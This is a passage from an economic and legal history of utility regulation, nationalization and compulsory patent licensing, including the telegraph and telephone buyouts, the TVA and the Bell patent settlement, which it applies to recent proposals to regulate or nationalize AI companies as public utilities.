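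Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson (1962) identified a problem that arises even with honest regulators. Suppose a utility can raise money at 6 percent and the commission allows it to earn 8 percent. It considers a $100 million plant that would save $5 million a year in fuel and labor. Leaving depreciation aside, the capital costs $6 million a year, so the plant wastes $1 million a year. But the company may charge customers $8 million a year for that capital, so its owners gain $2 million. Customers save $5 million and pay $8 million, so they lose $3 million a year.

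Later studies disagreed about how much utilities overinvested. Léon Courville found excess capital in American power plants in 1974, while William Boyes found none in 1976. Commissions can also reject wasteful projects, and a company keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs until the next rate case. When interest rates climbed in the 1970s, many utilities had to borrow at higher rates than regulators had assumed when setting their allowed return, which gave them an incentive to build too little. The theory is probably best read as a warning against setting the return too high, which is hard to avoid because commissions cannot observe exactly what investors require.

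### Breaking up the holding companies

State regulation covered the operating companies but largely missed the holding companies that owned them. A utility worth $100 million might raise half its money from bonds, a quarter from nonvoting preferred shares and a quarter from common shares. About half of the common shares, costing $12.5 million, would be enough to control it. If a holding company owned that stake and had raised its own money in the same proportions, about $1.6 million would be enough to control the holding company. Adding another holding company above it would reduce the amount needed to about $200,000.

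Insull and others built pyramids of holding companies in the 1920s. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electric business. They charged their own utilities for engineering and management, and the utilities passed the fees on to customers as operating costs. State commissions had little power over a parent company in another state. A small decline in a utility's profits could also wipe out the thin layer of shares at the top of the pyramid. Insull's group collapsed in 1932, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their savings. A jury acquitted Insull of fraud.

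Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which generally limited each group to a single connected system and allowed no more than two levels of holding companies above a utility. The Securities and Exchange Commission then spent two decades breaking up groups that exceeded these limits. In 1946 the Supreme Court rejected the claim that the breakups took property without compensation, because shareholders would receive the value of the separated businesses. Congress ended a few financiers' control over the industry without buying any shares. It repealed the act in 2005.

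### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The federal government already owned a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which it had started building during the First World War to power the production of explosives. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to build more dams, control floods and sell power, with preference for towns and cooperatives. President Franklin Roosevelt called it a yardstick, meaning that its costs would show whether private companies were charging too much. The companies objected, with some justification, that the comparison was unfair because the TVA had federal money and paid few taxes.

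The private power companies also sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in January 1939 because their franchises were not exclusive and gave them no legal right to be free of competition, even from the government. Meanwhile, another federal agency was offering towns grants and loans to build their own local networks. That August, Wendell Willkie, who headed the region's main holding company, sold the Tennessee Electric Power Company to the TVA and local governments for about $78.6 million. The sale was voluntary, but the owner had lost in court and would otherwise have had to compete with subsidized rivals for its remaining customers.

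Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti (2014) compared the TVA region with similar places elsewhere and found that manufacturing jobs there kept growing after the federal subsidies ended. They estimated that the program's national benefits exceeded its costs. But public ownership did not prevent overbuilding. The TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors and finished seven, even though it had no shareholders who would profit from a larger rate base.

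### Nationalization and sale in Europe

Under a 1926 law, a public board in Britain built national transmission lines and decided which power stations would run, but towns and companies still owned the stations. The state nationalized the rest of the industry in April 1948, absorbing more than 500 organizations. Private shareholders received government stock in amounts based on recent share prices. The towns, which had run much of the industry, received little more than relief from their electricity debts.

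France nationalized its electric companies in 1946, paid the owners in long-term bonds and created Électricité de France. From 1974 the company built reactors to a few standard designs, and by about 1990 nuclear plants produced roughly three-quarters of French electricity. Britain's generator was also state-owned but did much worse with its reactor program, so public ownership alone evidently did not determine the result. Work on Britain's Dungeness B station began in 1965, and it did not produce power until 1983.

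In 1990 Britain split up the state generator for England and Wales and then sold most of it. David Newbery and Michael Pollitt (1997) compared the results with what they estimated would have happened otherwise, and concluded that the change had permanently lowered costs by about 5 percent, equivalent to an extra 40 percent return on the assets. The new owners received more than the entire gain, leaving consumers and the government worse off than under continued state ownership, because prices did not fall as far as costs and the state had sold cheaply. The estimate depends on guesses about what the old generator would have built, and it cannot separate the effect of private ownership from that of competition, because Britain introduced them together.

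In 2024 the British government paid £630 million to buy back the organization that balances supply and demand on the grid. The transmission lines and most power stations remained privately owned.

### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Their main proposal is to separate cloud companies from businesses in the layers above, much as Congress stopped railroads from hauling their own coal. Google, for example, could not both rent computers to other developers and build its own models. Where Congress did not require separation, companies would have to serve all customers at published, uniform prices, which regulators might sometimes set. They prefer separation because officials can more easily tell whether a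 company owns a business than whether it has quietly favored one. They also want a public service to compete with private ones, which is close to Roosevelt's yardstick.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, would apply similar rules to three layers of the AI industry: foundation models, cloud computing and chips. It reports that three companies take 88 percent of revenue from foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. Three companies take 63 percent of cloud revenue, and Nvidia may have up to 95 percent of the market for AI chips. Ramzanali would start by requiring equal treatment and interoperability, the ability to switch between suppliers' products, in all three layers. Cloud providers would also face limits on foreign ownership and a duty to know their customers. The paper mentions rate-of-return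 regulation as a traditional tool but doesn't include it in these first proposals. In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), delivered to a Senate subcommittee in July, the proposed duty on model providers covers price, speed and quality of service.

The paper's public option depends on a crash that bankrupts data center owners. Governments could then buy the buildings and chips cheaply, sparing taxpayers boom prices, and run them as a public cloud, perhaps through the national laboratories. But chips age quickly, and the cheapest ones for sale might be nearly obsolete.

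*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) goes much further. It proposes turning the companies' research into something like national laboratories and running their computing as a public utility, with local or regional ownership. Investors and executives would get no golden parachute, and pay would follow civil service scales. The proposal applies only if the companies fail in the financial markets, and Schneier and Sanders do not predict when that might happen.

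The pay rule looks like the weakest part of the plan. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, a reply to an earlier Vanderbilt paper, Lockwood argues that leading AI staff will not join the government for its mission unless it also offers competitive pay and a good workplace. Schneier and Sanders say that dissatisfied employees can go elsewhere and that models lose their value within months, so a government that bought a developer and lost its researchers would soon own little but computers. Congress avoided part of this problem with the TVA by exempting it from the ordinary civil service rules.

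Lockwood also objects that utilities have to operate where their customers are, while AI companies face global competition. This is a strong argument against price control, since a developer could build its next data center abroad and still serve Americans. It is a much weaker argument against equal-treatment rules, which Congress could apply to anyone selling in the United States.

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state ownership and even partial stakes, because officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support. That is a real danger for a public laboratory with one research budget. A public cloud that rented computers to anyone would involve fewer such choices, though its operators would still have to ration the chips.

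### Which layer resembles a grid

Advocates of regulating AI as a utility disagree about which part of it to treat as the utility. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares foundation models to electric infrastructure, while the Open Markets Institute's *Competition policy, rigorously applied to AI, will ensure AI benefits the public* proposes regulating cloud computing as a utility.

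AI models are the poorest match for electricity. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, just as building a grid is expensive and supplying one more household is cheap. But they point out that a high fixed cost creates a natural monopoly only if it is large compared with the market. In their example, a developer spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running the model, and takes in more than $10 billion. A market that size has room for several developers, and customers may want more than one because the models differ. Training costs have grown since then, so the conclusion holds only while revenue keeps pace.

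The rate formula would suit developers badly in any case, because it would tie their profits to the value of their equipment, which would reward buying chips and discourage using them more efficiently. A developer with $100 billion of data centers and an allowed return of 10 percent could earn $10 billion a year for its investors. If its researchers found a way to serve the same customers with half the equipment, its rate base would eventually halve, and its allowed profit would fall to $5 billion.

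The chip market is more concentrated, as Goldstein and Salib concede, but Nvidia's position depends on its designs and software, and a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips. An American commission could order Nvidia to treat customers equally, though it could not set rates for the Taiwanese factories as Wisconsin did for its power companies.

The cloud comes closest to an electric utility, since cloud companies sell computing to all kinds of users from expensive buildings that can't be moved. But a data center is more like a power station than a grid. Several companies can each build one without much waste, just as many power stations can feed the same lines. British governments twice left the power stations to other owners while keeping or retaking control of how the grid ran. The comparison supports rules on fair access and easy switching between cloud companies more than it supports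 a protected monopoly with controlled prices.

State commissions already have power over data centers through the grid they depend on. If a utility builds new lines for a data center that then closes, the cost stays in the rate base, so other customers may have to pay for it. In July 2025, Ohio's commission ordered new large data centers in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

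## Telegraphs and telephones: buying out a private network

Private investors built Britain's telegraph and telephone networks, and the government later bought both on very different terms. In 1870 it took over the telegraph companies for twenty times their yearly profits. At the end of 1911 it took over the National Telephone Company, which was also profitable, but paid only for used equipment, land and buildings. The company's license was expiring, and it had accepted those terms in 1905.

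### The case against the telegraph companies

Officials told Francis Ronalds, an early inventor, that the telegraph was "of no use in times of peace." Investors began funding it anyway in 1837. The largest company, the Electric and International, paid its first dividend only in 1849, but by 1866 it was paying 10 percent a year.

Business groups led by Edinburgh's chamber of commerce began campaigning for state ownership in 1856. They complained of high charges, slow messages, and telegraph offices that were far from town centers or closed for much of the day. Many small towns had no office, while rival companies ran duplicate lines between cities. In 1865 the companies jointly withdrew a flat rate of one shilling (a twentieth of a pound) for twenty words between certain large cities. After that, a message sent more than 200 miles cost two shillings.

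The government asked Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, to study the question, and he recommended buying the companies. He argued that people used the telegraph more in Belgium and Switzerland, where the state ran it and charged less. Meyer (1907), in *The British State Telegraphs*, objects that Scudamore used incomplete British figures and ignored both foreign systems' losses on domestic messages. Meyer opposed public ownership in general, but much of his evidence comes from Scudamore's appendices. Scudamore also conceded that the companies had been reluctant to extend their lines while the state was thinking of buying them. The proposal had therefore caused some of the gaps in service that he cited in its favor.

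The companies offered to merge into one regulated firm. Parliament would cap the firm's prices, and the firm could raise its dividend above a set limit only if it also cut those prices. The British government preferred to buy the companies. Samuel Insull would propose a similar regulatory bargain for electricity thirty years later.

### Twenty years' profits

The government first offered the companies what they had invested, about £2.3 million, plus sums set by arbitration for expected growth and for the forced sale. The companies refused, citing the 1844 law that priced railways at 25 years' profits. They also turned down an offer of their highest recent share price plus an allowance for future profits. They then accepted "twenty years' purchase", or twenty times their net profit in the year to June 1868, and Parliament wrote this price into the *Telegraph Act 1868*.

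The Act was even more generous to the United Kingdom Telegraph Company, a newer and less profitable firm. Besides the twenty years' profits, the company received the market value of its ordinary shares, compensation for profits it might have made later, and a payment for having tried to establish a uniform shilling rate. Long-serving clerks who were not offered an equivalent post got a pension for life.

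The companies could hold out because Benjamin Disraeli's government wanted a deal before the 1868 election. Scudamore added that delay would be expensive because, with profits growing by 10 percent a year, nineteen times next year's profits would be more than twenty times this year's. George Goschen, a banker in the House of Commons, replied that no business earning 15 percent was worth twenty years' profits, because competitors would soon enter. Investors seem to have had similar doubts, since the Electric's shares had never sold for more than fourteen times the yearly dividend before speculation on a state purchase began. By Meyer's figures, the four companies in the original bill received about £4.8 million, roughly twice what they had invested.

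### Why the bill kept growing

In June 1868 the government told Parliament that buying and extending the telegraphs would cost £3 million to £4 million. The eventual cost was about £10 million. Even the estimates of July 1869, when the price of the companies was already known, were far too low:

| | Estimate in July 1869 | Eventual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies | £5.7 million | £5.8 million |
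| Railways' rights | £0.7 million | About £2 million |
| Rearranging, repairing and extending the lines | £0.3 million | £2.2 million by 1873 |
| Total | £6.7 million | About £10 million |

Most telegraph lines ran along railways, on land that the telegraph companies leased. The leases would expire in about 24 years on average, and the railways could then demand higher rents or start their own telegraph businesses. The state had to pay them to give up those prospects. Scudamore admitted to a committee that he had not known the terms of the leases when the bill passed its second reading, an important early vote. The Act left much of the railways' compensation to arbitrators, who took until 1879 to settle the last claims. Meyer found no official total and inferred the figure of about £2 million from later testimony.

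Scudamore had also assumed that each new office would need three-quarters of a mile of line, but the Post Office had to build about three miles for each. About £500,000 of the spending went on repairs, because some companies had let their equipment decay between 1868 and 1870, when they knew they were selling.

### Cheaper telegrams and persistent losses

The Post Office took over the telegraphs on February 5, 1870, and charged one shilling for twenty words anywhere in the country, about half what the companies had charged on average. It more than tripled the number of telegraph offices in London within a year. The public sent about 6.5 million telegrams in 1869 and 26.5 million in 1879–80, as Scudamore had predicted.

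His financial forecasts were much worse. He expected operating costs to take little more than half of revenue, but they averaged 92.5 percent up to 1901. Telegraph profits covered a year's interest on the purchase debt only six times, and by March 1906 taxpayers had paid about £4.5 million to make up the shortfall.

Meyer blames the losses on the House of Commons, which nearly halved the price of a telegram in the 1880s against the government's wishes and raised wages under pressure from postal workers. He does not blame the purchase price, because from 1892 the telegraphs did not even cover their running costs. His argument is convincing for the later decades, but in the 1870s the telegraphs earned an operating profit too small to pay the interest, so a lower purchase price would have reduced the loss. Some of the deficit was a subsidy that Parliament chose to give telegraph users. The economist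 Stanley Jevons, who had supported nationalization, doubted that it was worth the money and complained that men had used the telegraph to ask for a clean pocket handkerchief.

### A telephone license with an end date

Parliament had given the Post Office a monopoly on telegrams in 1869, so that no new company could take the profitable traffic between cities. The telephone was not patented until 1876, but in December 1880 a court ruled that it was legally a telegraph, which meant telephone companies needed the Post Office's permission to operate. The United Telephone Company still held the main patents, so it and the Post Office compromised. According to BT's *Private and municipal telephone companies*, the Post Office gave the company a 31-year license from January 1, 1881.

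The National Telephone Company later absorbed most of its rivals and paid the government 10 percent of its receipts from telephone exchanges. In 1892 the Commons rejected nationalization by 205 votes to 147. Much of the opposition concerned the cost of buying before the licenses expired, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

The Post Office improved its bargaining position. It bought the company's long-distance lines in 1896–97 and then built a competing local network in London. In 1904 it could have bought the whole business at a price set by arbitration, but Hansard (1904), the official record of Parliament, shows that it declined. Under an agreement of February 1905, it would instead buy the company's suitable plant, land and buildings when the license ended. It would pay nothing for past or future profits, or for the sale being compulsory.

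The company presumably accepted because waiting could have left it worse off. After 1911 it could not lawfully have run its exchanges, and few other buyers would have wanted them. The company also had no right to earn profits after the expiry date, so it is hard to argue that the state confiscated them. A critic could reply that the state had this advantage because a court had applied an old monopoly to a new invention.

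### Investment in the last years

A license that is about to expire discourages investment, as does a rail franchise near its end. The 1905 agreement partly solved this problem by requiring the Post Office to pay for useful equipment, even if the company had installed it recently. But spare capacity would earn the company nothing before the sale, and the Post Office could object to buying equipment it considered unsuitable.

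In March 1909 the two sides were still negotiating over construction for use after 1911. The Postmaster General said that the company was prepared to meet demand until then, and that the Post Office was already providing a considerable amount of equipment and renting it to the company (Hansard, 1909). The government was therefore paying for part of the network almost three years before it owned the rest. The network kept growing, from about 300,000 subscribers in 1904 to about half a million telephones by the end of 1911, although counts of subscribers and telephones are not quite comparable. The approaching expiry seems to have shifted some investment to the state rather than stopped it.

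### The award

The company and the Post Office could not agree on the equipment's value, so the Railway and Canal Commission, a specialized court, heard evidence for 73 days. According to Papers Past's *Claim for £20,000,000*, a January 1913 newspaper report, the company originally claimed £20,924,700 and was awarded £12,515,000. The judges worked out what the network had cost to build and subtracted an amount for wear. The company's stock fell from £130 to £109, so investors had evidently hoped for more.

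The company's lawyer put its net income for 1911 at £1,229,000. The formula used for the telegraphs would have multiplied that figure by twenty, giving a price of about £24.6 million, almost double the award.

Complaints about the service continued after the change of owner. The Post Office cut some long-distance rates in 1912, but in July 1914 a member of Parliament said that its telephone department "urgently needs discussion and examination" (Hansard, 1914). The telephones stayed in public ownership until the government sold a majority of British Telecom in 1984.

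### One company, two prices

Suppose a company has spent £10 million on a network that is now a quarter worn out. Under the telephone formula the state pays £7.5 million, whatever the company earns. Under the telegraph formula the price depends entirely on profit:

| Yearly profit | Price at twenty years' profits | Price at cost less depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £20 million | £7.5 million |
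| £375,000 | £7.5 million | £7.5 million |
| £100,000 | £2 million | £7.5 million |
| None | Nothing | £7.5 million |

The two prices are equal when the company earns 5 percent a year on the depreciated value of its network. The owners of a company that earns £1 million get £12.5 million more under the telegraph formula. The extra pays for whatever lets the company earn so much, which may be a good reputation, clever management or a lack of competitors. If the company is a monopoly, the state is buying back the power to overcharge, and it may have to keep prices high to pay the interest on the purchase.

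Each formula also affects how owners behave before the sale. If the company skips £50,000 of repairs in the year that sets the price, its profit rises by £50,000 and the state owes £1 million more under the telegraph formula. The telephone formula discourages this, because the arbitrators deduct for wear, but it rewards owners for installing equipment that nobody needs. It also pays nothing extra to investors who took a large risk and succeeded. Investors who expect such terms from the start will demand high profits during the license or refuse to invest.

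Neither formula would give a loss-making frontier AI company such as Anthropic the fair market value that American law usually requires. A price of twenty times profit would be zero, and a price based on equipment would leave out most of the value of the company's models, which it trains largely on rented machines.

### The American wires in 1918 and 1919

The US Post Office controlled the country's telephones and telegraphs for one year without buying them. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted permanent public ownership since 1913. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how he got temporary control instead, after telegraph operators threatened to strike during the First World War. A July 1918 resolution let the President take over the wires if national security required it, but only until a peace treaty was ratified. President Wilson used the power within a week,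 although the union had already called off its strike. Federal control began at midnight on July 31.

Congress had set the railroads' compensation by law but left the telephone companies' terms to Burleson. Theodore Vail, president of AT&T, which owned the Bell telephone system, told him, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." The contract they signed in October favored AT&T. The government promised to maintain the network, pay the taxes, cover any losses and keep up AT&T's dividend of $8 a share. The company's managers continued to run the system.

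Supporters of public ownership had expected lower rates. Burleson instead introduced installation charges, raised long-distance rates by 20 percent and approved higher local rates. Together, these increases came to about $50 million. Courts in ten states blocked some of them until the Supreme Court ruled in June 1919 that federal war powers covered local rates too. The Treasury still had to pay the companies about $13 million for losses. As with the railroads, the higher rates and losses are weak evidence against public management, because wages and the price of materials had risen sharply and the same managers were still running the companies.

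The rate increases angered customers and state regulators, and Burleson lost the unions' support because of his hostility to strikes. He had few allies left when the companies asked for their property back after the war, and the government returned it on July 31, 1919. Janson and Yoo also stress the need for capital, since each new telephone required about $150. AT&T could raise the money by selling shares, whereas the government would have had to tax, borrow or raise rates. This made public ownership less attractive but not impossible, since European governments financed their telephone networks for decades.

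### Why Bell accepted regulation

AT&T opposed government control of its rates until competitors, who entered the market in 1894, reduced its share to about half. Prices and profits fell, and the company struggled to raise capital. In 1907, with the share at that level, bankers installed Vail as president. He began buying competitors and argued that everyone should be able to call everyone else through a single system. Because its customers would have no alternative, he accepted that public officials should supervise its rates.

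Regulation was also a way for AT&T to avoid something worse. In 1913 the company faced a federal antitrust suit and Burleson's campaign for public ownership. That September it told newspaper readers that "our interests were best served when the public interests were best served" (Morning Enterprise, *Mutual Relations and Interests of the Bell System and Public*, 1913). In December it settled with the government through the Kingsbury Commitment, named after one of its vice presidents. AT&T agreed to stop buying direct competitors, to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines.

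Burleson then helped AT&T recover its monopoly. He believed competing telephone systems were wasteful, and during the year of federal control he ordered companies to pursue mergers and approved 34 of them. Congress made such mergers easier in 1921. An antitrust settlement in 1956 forced AT&T to license its patents to other companies, but it remained a regulated monopoly until another settlement broke it up in 1984.

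## Patented inventions: compulsory licenses, government use and secrecy

Under the antitrust settlement of 1956, AT&T kept its wires, factories and customers but could no longer stop others from using the inventions it had already patented. A patent normally lets its owner do this for a limited time, now usually 20 years from the application, in exchange for publishing a description of the invention.

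Because the description is public, a government that wants to spread a patented technology can do so by not enforcing the owner's right against some or all users, without seizing a factory or a file. Governments have done this in several ways, and they have also used the patent system to keep inventions secret.

| Measure | Who may use the invention | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Government use | The government and its contractors | Compensation, if necessary through a lawsuit |
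| Compulsory license | Companies the government chooses | A royalty |
| Antitrust settlement | Usually anyone who applies | A reasonable royalty, or nothing |
| Wartime seizure | Companies the government or its agent licenses | Often nothing, if the owner is an enemy |
| March-in on publicly funded inventions | Applicants the funding agency approves | Reasonable license terms |
| Secrecy order | Only people with official permission | A claim for proven losses |

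### The aircraft pool of 1917

Orville and Wilbur Wright paid for their own experiments. They kept their airplane level by twisting its wings, and their 1906 patent claimed any system that moved the outer edges of the wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a rival builder, used hinged flaps instead. The Wrights sued him in 1909, and Orville won in 1914, after Wilbur's death. Curtiss then made a small change to his controls, which forced the Wright company to sue again. By 1916 Curtiss had his own patent on flaps, so two companies had claims on practically every American airplane.

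Bittlingmayer (1988) reports in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* that as the United States approached war, Wright-Martin, which had taken over the Wright patent, demanded $1,000 per airplane. Some manufacturers hesitated to accept military contracts because Wright-Martin might sue them. In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked the industry to settle, and a federal advisory committee proposed that manufacturers pool their patents. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee offered a royalty of 1.25 percent, while Wright-Martin wanted 5 percent. The committee backed its offer by promising large orders and threatening to condemn the patents. Wright-Martin gave in after Congress passed legislation to condemn them.

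The pool began in July 1917. Its members could use one another's airplane patents, and each paid $200 for every plane it built. Of this, $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association that ran the pool. Payments to Wright-Martin would stop when they reached $2 million or its patent expired. Curtiss would then receive $175 a plane, up to the same limit. Wright-Martin needed about 14,800 planes to reach the limit, which would have brought it $14.8 million at its original price. Both companies had received their full $2 million by 1933, while all other patent owners together had received $360,000.

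Members also had to share their future patents, and they got no royalty unless three arbitrators decided that an invention was a real advance, such as a "radical departure from previous practice." Between 1929 and 1935 members brought 159 patents to arbitration. The arbitrators refused payment for 87 and granted it for 51.

Historians disagree about whether patents had blocked the aircraft industry. *Patent Wars Sidebar*, on a website about the Wrights, summarizes research showing that aircraft production, patenting and investment were all rising before 1917. It adds that Wright-Martin's 5 percent royalty was normal for the time and that European manufacturers typically paid more. If that is right, the government mostly used its position as the largest customer to force down royalties. Bittlingmayer accepts that manufacturers feared lawsuits but also attributes the modest royalties to the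 threat of government action.

The pool lasted until 1975, three years after the Justice Department sued to end it. The department argued that companies had less reason to invent when their rivals could use the results. Bittlingmayer doubts that this was the pool's main effect. American aircraft improved greatly during the pool's 58 years, but the military paid for much of the research, so this progress is poor evidence of how private companies behave when they must share their inventions.

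### Using a patent without permission

The government already had another way to get patented equipment. In 1910, Congress had allowed patent owners to sue the government for compensation, and in 1918 it extended the rule to work by contractors. Under the current version, section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, if the government uses a patented invention without a license, or authorizes a contractor to do so on its behalf, the owner can sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation." The owner cannot get a court order to stop the use. The government can use the invention without an emergency and without negotiating first.

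Suppose an agency needs a million doses of a drug that its patent owner sells for $100 each and another manufacturer can supply for $10. The agency can buy from the other manufacturer. If a court later sets the royalty at $5 a dose, the government pays $15 million in all instead of $100 million. Just the threat of such a purchase can lower the patent owner's price. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary threatened to buy generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer roughly halved what it charged the government.

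Contractors have less protection than the statute appears to give them. Bittlingmayer notes that aircraft contracts customarily required the manufacturer to repay the government for any award to a patent owner. More recently, a court ruled that Moderna, not the government, must face a multibillion-dollar patent suit over its COVID-19 vaccine. Industry groups asked an appeals court to reverse the decision, according to Law360's *AIPLA, NAM Rally Behind Moderna's Fight Over Vax Patents*. Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports that another Moderna defense failed in a separate case brought by Northwestern University. Moderna had argued that its customer, the government, held a license from the university.

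### German patents in American hands

Economists have studied two large compulsory licensing programs in detail. The first began during the First World War, when German companies dominated the more advanced parts of the chemical industry. Between 1900 and 1910 they received 70 percent of all US patents on synthetic organic compounds. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American companies use enemy patents that would help the war effort. A year later, a week before the armistice, Congress allowed the government to confiscate all enemy patents.

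A new private corporation, the Chemical Foundation, bought the chemical patents from the government for about $270,000 and licensed them to American companies. It collected nearly $700,000 in royalties. The government later tried to undo the sale, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1926 and said that Congress could take enemy property without compensation. American owners would have had a much stronger claim to compensation.

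In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) examined how the licensing of German patents affected American inventors. They used the patent office's categories to divide organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields. In 336 of these fields, American companies had licensed at least one of 727 German patents. Moser and Voena compared the change in American patenting in those fields with the change in the others, using almost 129,000 patents from 1875 to 1939. Tariffs and better scientific education should have helped both groups, so a larger increase in the licensed fields would suggest that the licenses caused the difference.

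American inventors received about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed field, when the postwar average across all fields was 0.62 a year. After further checks, Moser and Voena put the increase at about 20 percent. Companies chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. But French inventors, who could not use the licenses, showed no similar increase. The results also held when Moser and Voena compared fields by which patents companies could have licensed, whether or not they did.

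Most of the benefit took years to arrive. Companies obtained most licenses between 1919 and 1922, but the largest effect appeared in patents granted after 1931. American chemists had the right to make German products long before they knew how to make them. Du Pont's early batches of indigo dye came out green. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug by following the German patent. BASF had left critical information out of its patent on making ammonia, and American companies needed nearly a decade to copy the process.

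A license of its own increased Du Pont's patenting in a field about four times as much as a license held by another company did, which suggests that its chemists eventually learned how to improve the products by making them. This comparison is weaker than the main one because Du Pont may have picked fields in which it already planned to do research.

### How the German companies responded

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, found that German companies whose inventions the Americans had licensed increased their patenting by 30 percent, even though a royalty cut might be expected to discourage the original inventors.

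An earlier version, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015), gives more detail on German patenting as a whole. It covers 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930 in 212 fields, 101 of which included at least one patent licensed in the United States. Before 1919, German inventors applied for about 10.8 patents a year in each of those 101 fields. Afterward they applied for roughly three more a year than the trend in other fields would predict, an increase of 28 percent. Some of the extra patents probably had little value. The increase falls to 17 percent if only patents that owners paid to renew for at least five years are counted.

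Baten and colleagues attribute the result to competition. New companies entered the licensed fields, and the established ones had to invent more to stay ahead. The increase was largest in fields where a few companies had held most of the patents. However, the licensed fields were already producing more patents than other fields before the war, and their patenting may have been growing slightly faster, which is a reason for caution about the result.

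The seizure also left most of the Germans' reward for new inventions in place. The American government took patents they already had in the United States, which reduced their income from old inventions. But they kept their patents at home, and in the 1920s they returned to the American market and patented new inventions there.

### Opening Bell's patents

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made nearly all American telephone equipment. The Defense Department, which depended on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, lobbied to keep the Bell System together. In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents, and in January 1956 the two sides settled on roughly those terms. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to almost anyone, license later ones for reasonable royalties, and stay out of businesses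 other than telecommunications.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Their working paper (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the increase by counting citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if those are free to use. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners, matched by publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. Other companies then began to cite the Bell patents more often, and over five years the increase was 17 percent, or around 1,000 extra citations.

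Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain. Their citations rose by 32 percent, while those of large, old companies rose by about 6 percent. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales, which do not sound prohibitive, so small companies may have benefited as much from avoiding negotiations as from saving on royalties. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) roughly estimates that the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion.

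Bell's patents covered the transistor and many other inventions with uses outside telephony. Making the patents free to use had no measurable effect in telephone equipment. Bell's local telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other companies, so a competitor could now legally build a better telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to.

### Why a rare license is different from a regular one

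Both programs increased invention, but neither shows what would happen if companies expected all their inventions to be compulsorily licensed. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on research that has an even chance of earning $3 billion or nothing. The expected income is $1.5 billion, so the project is worth trying. If the company expects a compulsory license to halve its income from a success, the expected income falls to $750 million, and the company will not start the project.

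A government that waits until the research has succeeded avoids this problem, because the invention already exists. The public gains from cheaper access, and the company still earns $1.5 billion. But every government is tempted to do this after every success, and investors know it. The policy that looks best after an invention differs from the one a government would want to promise beforehand, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. Baten and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing can promote innovation if governments can credibly limit it to exceptional emergencies. The German companies could see the seizure as such an exception because it resulted from a world war.

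AT&T is a partial exception, since Bell Labs went on inventing even though AT&T had to keep licensing its new patents after 1956. But as a regulated monopoly, AT&T could recover its research costs from telephone customers, so it depended much less on patent income than an ordinary company would. Its example suggests that a permanent duty to license does little harm to an owner with another secure source of income.

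### Secrecy orders

Publishing an invention can also help an enemy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent a system that the United States had used in both world wars. The patent office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defense agencies. According to the Federal Register (2025), the office must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security. The applicant then cannot receive the patent and needs permission to tell anyone about the invention. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

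The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* shows 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The government issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Most orders concern inventions by the government or its contractors. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, calculates that private inventors received about 15 a year on average. These inventors have little warning, because the list of sensitive subjects is secret. A 1971 list, since made public, included solar cells and inflatable boats.

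An inventor who knowingly breaks a secrecy order can go to prison for two years. Inventors who comply can claim compensation, but Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* notes that they usually need evidence of lost sales or investors, which is hard to collect when they can't discuss the invention. In one case, the court accepted that lost financing could justify a claim but awarded nothing because the inventor's figures were speculative. If the agency and the inventor can't agree on an amount, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Congress had used the same percentage for radio stations in 1927.

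### Inventions the public paid for

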